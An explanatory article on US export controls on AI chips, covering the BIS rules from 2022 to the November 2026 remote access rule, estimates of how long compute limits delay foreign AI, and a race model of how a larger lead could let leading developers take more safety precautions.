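# GPU export controls as a way to slow foreign AI development and ease the AI race

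## What do AI chip export controls restrict?

AI chip export controls are US government rules that require a licence to sell or transfer the most powerful AI processors to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The first large set dates from October 2022 and aimed mainly at China, and BIS has revised it repeatedly since. Officials have defended the controls chiefly on military grounds. People worried about AI safety see two further reasons to support them. Fewer chips abroad could delay powerful AI there and keep it in fewer hands, and a larger American lead could give the leading developers room to slow down. Both arguments depend on what the rules cover, which has changed considerably, most recently in November 2026.

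### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are descendants of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games, and most come from one American company, Nvidia. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers using examples until the model's output is good. Training and running a model both consist mainly of repeated multiplication and addition, which GPUs do well.

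Developers need so many chips because training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The largest training runs had reached 10^26 operations by 2025. A single H100 would need about 7,900 years for a run of that size. A developer who wants to finish in three months needs about 32,000 of them, connected closely enough to exchange results constantly. Developers need still more chips to serve the finished model to millions of users and to run the experiments researchers use to find out what to train next. People in the field call the total computing power available for all this "compute".

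Very few firms can supply the hardware used for advanced AI. Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips but leave the manufacturing to others, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The fast memory beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC in turn relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and those machines contain American components. A government that wants to limit who gets AI chips can therefore do so through a handful of companies in a few allied countries. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are much harder to control because they can be sent across borders as files.

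### How a US export rule works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal basis for the controls, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. A seller first checks the product's classification number, which is 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The seller then checks which group the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put the destination country in. The most important group here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran.

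If exporting an item to a particular destination requires a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS nearly always refuses. "Case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open, and a "presumption of approval" makes approval likely. The same licence requirement can therefore amount to a ban or to paperwork, depending on the review policy, which is easy to overlook in news reports that describe chips as "banned" or "allowed".

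The rules also depend on the buyer and the purpose. Some apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden end use or end user, but the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid liability by not asking questions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy freely. In October 2023, for example, BIS added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) then needed a licence to send them the chips it had made for them. In 2025 BIS extended the list to affiliates of the companies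 on it, then suspended that extension for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it prolongs the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The foreign direct product rule lets American export controls apply to a foundry in Taiwan. An item made abroad falls under US regulations if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory uses some of these. BIS widened the rule's reach in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which also tightened the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. The policy would be weak without the rule, since almost none of the controlled chips ship from American factories.

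### From October 2022 to the review policy of January 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the purpose was to keep China from getting technologies that would modernise its armed forces, and it gave the same reason when it revised the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

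BIS uses a measure it now calls total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length puts different chips on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

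In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then legally sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed but a slower link. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition about the link. It also added a measure of performance density (TPP relative to the area of the chip) to stop sellers from avoiding the limit by using several small chips instead of one large one. The revision extended the licence requirement to around 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the chips were delivered. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the new limits.

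The Biden administration's last and most ambitious step was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. It expanded the controls, which had focused on China and its likely suppliers, into a worldwide licensing system with different treatment for different tiers of countries. It also controlled the export of model weights (the parameters of a trained model) for the most advanced models whose developers keep them private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions get the chips and models they needed.

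Alongside it, BIS issued a rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Export limits on Nvidia's chips do little if a Chinese company can design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it under another customer's name. The rule therefore required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip until they could show otherwise. A later notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists three ways to overcome this presumption, which depend on whether BIS had approved the designer or the packaging firm, or whether the designer met set criteria.

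Companies would have had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. American industry and several allied governments had protested against the rule, as Morrison Foerster recount in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the next eighteen months. BIS explained in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, that it was enforcing the requirement only for the older list of countries and for companies headquartered or with an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operated.

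Policy towards China itself alternated between tightening and loosening in the same period. In April 2025 the government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there, and in July it promised to grant such licences. Nvidia also hoped to sell the more powerful B30A, a chip from its newest generation with about half the processing power of the B300, but the administration refused in November. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds. One reason for allowing the sales was the hope of keeping Chinese buyers on American hardware.

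BIS put that decision into law in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but larger and faster memory, which TPP does not measure and which matters a lot for running models. A B30A with half the computing power of a B300 would have a TPP of about 27,000 and would not qualify. BIS also requires that shipments to China not exceed half of the volume that goes to American customers, that the exporter check its buyers, and that an independent laboratory test the chips. The rule did not remove any chips from the controlled list and changed only how likely BIS is to approve an application.

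### The remote access rule of November 2026

All of these rules dealt with where chips go and who receives them. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet, so the chips never move. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review attributes much of that rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

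In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the Diffusion Rule and was working on new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). On 16 November BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it binds at once while BIS collects comments for 60 days. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), contained an unusual detail: BIS had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had also written it. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it at all. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is simply the term that an executive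 order now prescribes for AI in federal documents.)

The central provision is a new licence requirement that applies anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. At 15,832 for an H100, the limit works out at 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses it. The National Law Review did the same sum for other models:

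| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company with just under the new threshold's worth of H100s would need more than ten years to complete the training run of 10^26 operations described above. It could still train smaller models, run existing ones for a modest number of users and do a fair amount of research.

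BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites joined by digital connections so that they share work as one pool. A developer therefore can't stay below the limit by renting 750 chips in each of twenty linked sites. Twenty sites without such links would each stay below it, but a developer would find it hard to train one large model across them. Running many copies of a finished model needs much less communication between sites, so the threshold looks easier to avoid for that purpose.

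The licence requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre in Thailand bought its hardware for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence. Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are, and who owns or controls them. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The requirement also covers indirect service. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that rents to a non-Chinese customer, which then trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or "face future export restrictions".

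The rule has gaps, some of them deliberate. BIS exempts computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software that shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, provided that someone reports the arrangement and the system generates no new content. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may still approve large rentals. According to the National Law Review, the rule also does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never left the country.

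BIS also used the document to reinterpret its 2023 rule. That rule forbade unlicensed exports of chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and most of the industry took the phrase to mean the company that received the hardware. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered data centres abroad where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half the total compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS is therefore asking companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

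The two tests cover different cases. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 900 of them to a Chinese company. That is 45 per cent of the capacity and about 14.2 million TPP, so only the new threshold applies. If a centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the total is 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But the company uses 60 per cent of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the supplier has needed a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review treats them as retroactive lawmaking. Those objections are persuasive, given how long BIS had let the trade go on openly.

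The rest of the rule concerns physical chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any use, because BIS sees an increased risk of diversion there, meaning illegal transfer to a forbidden buyer. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries with such a requirement, including these five. Companies with an American parent can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption doesn't apply to the data centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could import chips without a licence but still need permission to rent a thousand of them to a Chinese customer.

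Summaries of the November rule disagree about how it treats the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of AI chips. Holland & Knight list the country among the destinations that face a new licence requirement. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* says the rule preserves the favourable treatment that the Emirates won in July 2026. BIS's summary names only the other five countries. The July rule largely settles the disagreement. According to the Federal Register text, BIS moved the Emirates into a more trusted country group but said it would "continue enforcing" the licence requirement for AI chips unless every recipient was an Emirati government agency or a company on an approved list. That list included the local subsidiaries of certain American firms and two Emirati AI companies, whose approval expires in April 2027 unless they "become US companies" (a phrase BIS left undefined) or BIS renews it.

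So the obligation already existed in practice. The November rule probably had to include it explicitly because the Emirates were no longer in any of the restricted groups, and repealing the worldwide requirement would otherwise have left them with no requirement. Buyers outside the approved list need a licence, with a presumption of approval, which is much easier than what Malaysian or Brazilian buyers now face. The new data centre control also applies in the Emirates, even to approved companies.

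BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, and it has removed several of the ways foundries could rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is in one of the restricted groups or the five newly added countries. Foundries and packaging firms also need a licence to ship such chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" by BIS nor "authorised" under its criteria. Holland & Knight expects immediate trouble for designers in Israel, who can't qualify as authorised because of their location. The rules are aimed at Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and look for a manufacturer abroad, but they clearly cover other designers too.

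Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The repeal is largely a formality, but it does remove the control on exporting private model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which Morrison Foerster regard as a major point. Without that scope, much of the new data centre control would cover little.

### Bills before Congress

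It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to do all this. The Export Control Reform Act gives it power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing time is a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to the statute, apparently because it thought the existing law was insufficient. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the legal position on 18 November. WilmerHale found it unclear whether the current statute can support every part of the rule. A data centre operator challenging the rule in court would first argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

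Other bills would limit the government's freedom to allow direct sales. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, would let Congress block particular chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

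## How would fewer chips delay powerful AI abroad and keep it in fewer hands?

With fewer advanced chips, foreign developers have less compute, so they should build powerful AI later than they otherwise would, and fewer of them should build it at all. This direct pathway from export controls to AI safety doesn't require anyone in the United States to behave more carefully. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues along these lines and considers the controls very successful, though it also competes with the Chinese firms they restrict. The basic reasoning is sound, but it supports a delay of months, or perhaps a couple of years, and published AI models weaken the argument that the controls keep powerful AI in fewer hands.

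### What developers need chips for

The most obvious use of these chips is training. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs, and cites experts who think the figure could reach millions by 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A developer with too few chips can train for longer, but a run that takes three months on 32,000 H100s takes a year on 8,000, and by then the model has newer rivals.

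A compute shortage matters most in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said of the remote access rule in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu might delay its next flagship model from November to early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Both claims come from anonymous sources within weeks of the rule, so they are better evidence that the rule would delay releases than of how long the delays would be.

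Developers also need chips for research. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that most of the compute AI companies pay for goes to experiments. Researchers try an idea on a small model, check whether it still works on a larger one, and discard most ideas. With fewer chips they test fewer ideas each month, so their later models improve more slowly. This effect is hard to see from outside because it doesn't show up in any particular model.

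Finally, the supply of chips limits how many copies of a finished model a developer can run at once, and so how much work the model can do in a day. This matters for safety because a model that can find security flaws in software is much more dangerous in 100,000 copies than in ten. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that even a stolen model takes compute to deploy at scale.

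Training models, running experiments and serving users all compete for the same chips, which helps to explain why good Chinese models keep appearing despite the controls. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than any single training run. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can still gather enough of them for one strong model, but it will struggle to run thousands of experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time. One impressive model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* similarly argues that the chip controls haven't prevented highly competitive Chinese models but may make it harder to deploy them widely.

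### A later frontier or fewer developers

A chip shortage can delay the restricted country's best model (timelines) and reduce the number of developers there who can build a model of a given power (proliferation). People often confuse these effects, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose a country would have imported 400,000 advanced chips under open trade, divided equally among ten companies, and export controls cut this to 100,000. If the ten companies still share equally, each has 10,000 chips instead of 40,000. All ten may survive, but the country's best model comes later. If one company gets all 100,000 chips, the other nine drop out, but the remaining company has more than the 40,000 it would have had under open trade. The controls have then reduced proliferation, but the country's best model may come sooner than it would have without them.

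The November 2026 rule could affect the number of Chinese developers more than the timing of the best Chinese model, if some smaller developers fail and their engineers move to larger companies. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have no other profitable business and must keep releasing models to raise money. But the rule could also hurt the larger companies. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Alibaba, like Moonshot, relies more heavily than other developers on overseas data centres, and Tencent's president has said that training of its own models will slow.

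Which effect matters more depends on the danger. Having fewer developers helps most if the concern is that a careless one will lose control of a powerful system, because each developer who drops out removes one chance of that happening and the rest can more easily agree on precautions. If the concern is what a hostile government would do with powerful AI, the most important thing is how soon its best developer succeeds, and concentrating the chips among fewer developers could make things worse.

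### Why the controls buy time and not permanent exclusion

The compute needed for any fixed capability falls every year, so a developer with a limited stock of chips eventually reaches it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of training to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

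A common estimate is that language model algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. A company just under the limit in the remote access rule would need more than ten years to complete one of the largest training runs of 2025. If efficiency triples every year, then by 2029 the same company could match the resulting model with 1/81 of the computation, in about seven weeks.

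Pilz and colleagues express the relationship in a small model. Let i be the money a developer spends on training, f_h the function that turns money into operations and f_a the function that turns operations into performance. Performance is then p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, with two consequences:

- The *access effect*: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it.
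- The *performance effect*: a given budget buys better performance each year, so developers who could already afford the old level move beyond it.

Both effects follow from the same improvements, and together they explain how capabilities can spread while the leader stays ahead. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a company with a very large budget is the first to reach a new capability. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the first company has far better models.

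Export controls have little effect on algorithmic efficiency, since algorithms spread easily across borders. They reduce the number of operations a foreign developer can get for its money. This sets the developer back, but the performance of its AI still rises each year. To keep that performance below a fixed level permanently, the US government would have to keep tightening the chip limit as fast as efficiency improves. Keeping it behind the American frontier is much easier, since this only requires the gap in compute to persist.

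Whether it is enough to keep foreign developers behind the frontier depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues note that followers can catch up more easily when performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2000s, and further progress by the leaders has hardly mattered since. Some dangerous capabilities may be similar. If a foreign model is good enough to help someone design a pathogen, a much better American model is reassuring only if it helps to defend against the pathogen, and Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. In such cases, the value of the controls depends on how well governments use the delay to prepare.

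### How long is the delay?

A simple formula gives a rough answer. Let R be the compute gap, meaning the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Let G be the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. Suppose G is the same on both sides. If the leader reaches some capability today with effective compute E, the follower has E/R. After t years the follower has (E/R) × G^t, which equals E when G^t = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

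lag = ln R / ln G

For R = 6 and G = 3, this is 1.79 / 1.10 ≈ 1.63 years, or about 20 months. The other combinations below are calculated the same way. The values of R and G are assumed for illustration.

| Compute gap (R) | Lag if G = 3 | Lag if G = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 20 months | about 8 months |
| 12 | about 27 months | about 11 months |

Doubling the gap adds about eight months to the lag at G = 3 and about three months at G = 15, whatever the starting point. So the same number of leaked chips shortens the lag more when the controls are working better. A follower at R = 12 can halve the gap to R = 6 with extra chips equal to a twelfth of the leader's stock, while a follower at R = 2 would need half the leader's stock to halve the gap and reach parity.

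Faster progress also shortens the lag, but this doesn't mean that the follower's models are closer in quality. At any given date the follower is behind by a factor of R in effective compute, regardless of G. A lag of eight months in a fast-moving field can therefore reflect the same difference in ability as a lag of 20 months in a slower one.

G is 15 if hardware grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and 3 if the stock of hardware stays constant and only efficiency improves. The hardware figure is fairly solid, but the efficiency figure is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency from models' test scores, training compute and release dates, finds between no improvement and fiftyfold a year across three families of models. For the models that use compute most efficiently,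 its central estimate is about ninefold, with a range of three to forty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone, and more than thirtyfold with improvements made after pretraining, though the second figure relies on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

This disagreement has a limited effect on the estimated lag because the formula uses logarithms. With R = 6 and hardware growing fivefold a year, the lag is about 13 months if efficiency doesn't improve at all and about 4 months if it improves fiftyfold a year. The formula therefore leaves open whether the delay is a few months or a year, but it makes a decade very unlikely for a follower whose compute keeps growing.

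An estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, fits the faster case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's calculation that American companies' sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies a G of about 13 in the formula. The agreement is some reassurance about the formula, but it isn't independent evidence, because IFP also started from how capabilities have grown with compute.

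The assumption of equal growth is more doubtful, because controls can slow the growth of a follower's compute as well as reduce its current amount. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year while the follower's hardware doesn't grow at all, so its effective compute only triples. A sixfold gap would become thirtyfold (6 × 15 / 3 = 30), which is a lag of about three years at the follower's slower rate. This is an extreme case, since China makes its own chips and obtains others illegally, but it shows why the growth of a country's chip supply matters at least as much as its current size.

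Efficiency gains may also differ between the two sides. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that they depend strongly on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be only twentyfold for very small training runs of 10^16 operations. If that pattern continues at larger scales, a follower restricted to smaller runs benefits less from each new method and falls further behind than the formula implies. The effect is probably modest for China. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 400 million times as many as those very small runs.

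Not all of the lag can be credited to the export controls, because R also includes other causes, such as a lack of money. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese companies to both. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together these figures give a compute gap of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4. The controls account for the factor of 1.6, which means a lag of two months at G = 15 and five at G = 3. That is probably too low, because companies spend less on chips when they can't legally buy the good ones.

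The other adjustment converts a delay in compute into a delay in capability. ChinaTalk measures the effect of the remote access rule in "months of compute delay", meaning how much later Chinese compute reaches a given level because of the rule. The resulting delay in capability is shorter, because efficiency improves in the meantime. If hardware grows fivefold a year and G is 15, twelve months of compute delay become ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months, of capability delay.

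### Copying and the division of chips

A follower can learn from the leader, but the formula assumes it develops everything with its own compute. Epoch AI considers several ways companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. Inventing better algorithms is unlikely to be enough, since richer companies can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Imitating published or leaked methods helps, but the leaders can also copy ideas from the companies behind them.

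Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on methods in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip much of that computation by training on the finished answers. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent by training it on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. Gains on a single test exaggerate the general benefit. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

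In the formula, distillation has the same effect as a smaller R. IFP estimates that it eliminates about half of the 13-month lead, which is equivalent to reducing R from 16 to 4. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates agree, but the evidence is thin, and both IFP and Epoch AI rely on the same few experiments with DeepSeek's models. If the estimates are roughly right, chip controls achieve much more when American companies also protect their models' outputs. Anthropic has said that its new safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but doesn't expect this to last.

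How a country divides its chips among firms can matter as much as copying. Suppose the United States has twelve times as much compute as China and four American companies share it equally. If China pooled all its chips in one project, that project would have a third as much compute as each American company, so R would be 3 and the lag at G = 15 would be about 5 months. If six Chinese companies shared the chips equally, R for each would be 18 and the lag about 13 months. The Chinese government could therefore shorten the delay considerably without importing more chips, but China would have fewer developers.

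### Published models

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the claim about proliferation. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most leading Chinese developers publish their best models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months.

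Export controls may delay the training of an open model, but nobody can recall the model once people have copied it. A criminal group or small state that could never afford a large training run gets the capability when somebody else publishes it. For these users, the relevant delay is the roughly four months by which open models trail closed ones, plus the time they need to get the model running.

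*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a developer's decision to keep its own model private, but its reasoning also applies to chips. An actor may obtain a capability by several routes, such as independent development, theft, distillation or someone else's release, and it has the capability as soon as the quickest route succeeds. If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, the expected wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. For example, if independent development has a rate of 0.5 a year and all other routes together also have a rate of 0.5, the expected wait is one year. Controls that made independent development impossible would lengthen the wait to two years, but could not lengthen it further without closing the other routes. A chip ban adds no direct delay for an actor with no realistic prospect of training a model itself.

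The controls can still delay open models. If a chip shortage makes Chinese developers finish their flagship models later, they also publish them later, and everyone who depends on those models waits too. This indirect delay may be the main way chip controls affect small groups. It would disappear if American companies published equally good models, which chip export controls don't prevent. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, now repealed, covered only private models.

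Running a large open model also takes hardware. Commey counts an actor as having effective access only once it has both the model and whatever it needs to use it, and cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a release that requires a lot of compute. Chip controls can therefore limit very large-scale use, such as a government running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model. They offer much less protection against a group that needs only a few copies, which may be enough for misuse such as getting help with a biological weapon.

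### Who is affected besides China?

The other countries under the US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, have no developers close to the frontier, so the controls there mainly raise the cost of entering the field. The licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil serve mostly to keep chips and computing power from reaching China.

Existing export controls don't depend on how carefully a country regulates AI, so a reckless developer in an allied country can buy as many chips as it can pay for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states whose regulation of advanced AI had passed an international inspection could import advanced chips. Belfield sees the existing export controls as a starting point and thinks the plan is feasible because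 many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, the number of manufacturers ranges from 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control. But the plan relies on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it.

Such an agreement would fit the proliferation argument better than the current rules do, because it would apply to any country that failed the same safety test. It still would not restrict small groups that download published models. Export controls also do not restrict the leading American developers. These developers have the most compute, so by Pilz and colleagues' reasoning they will usually be the first to train models with dangerous capabilities.

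## How could a larger lead let the leading country slow down?

Export controls could still change how carefully the leading American developers work. A company that spends a month on extra safety tests loses first place if its closest rival is two weeks behind, but keeps most of its lead if the rival is a year behind. Chip controls could therefore improve AI safety indirectly, by widening the American lead and giving developers time to be careful. It is much less clear that anyone would use the lead this way, because the leading American companies compete mostly with each other and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

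### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

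A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

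s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without provoking a challenge, so its safety level is Δ/e and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. Once Δ reaches e, the leader can afford complete safety. With e = 0.8, the results are:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to win, and it can expect the same 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) if it does nothing. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.7, the second team could have won with a safety level just under 0.3. It would have done so, because that is better than the 0.14 it could expect from doing nothing.

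These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts. Increasing the lead reduces the risk until Δ equals e, and further increases have no effect. Enmity matters just as much as the lead. With a lead of 0.2, halving e from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 75 to 50 per cent, as doubling the lead would. If export controls raised both the lead and the enmity by a quarter, the risk would stay the same.

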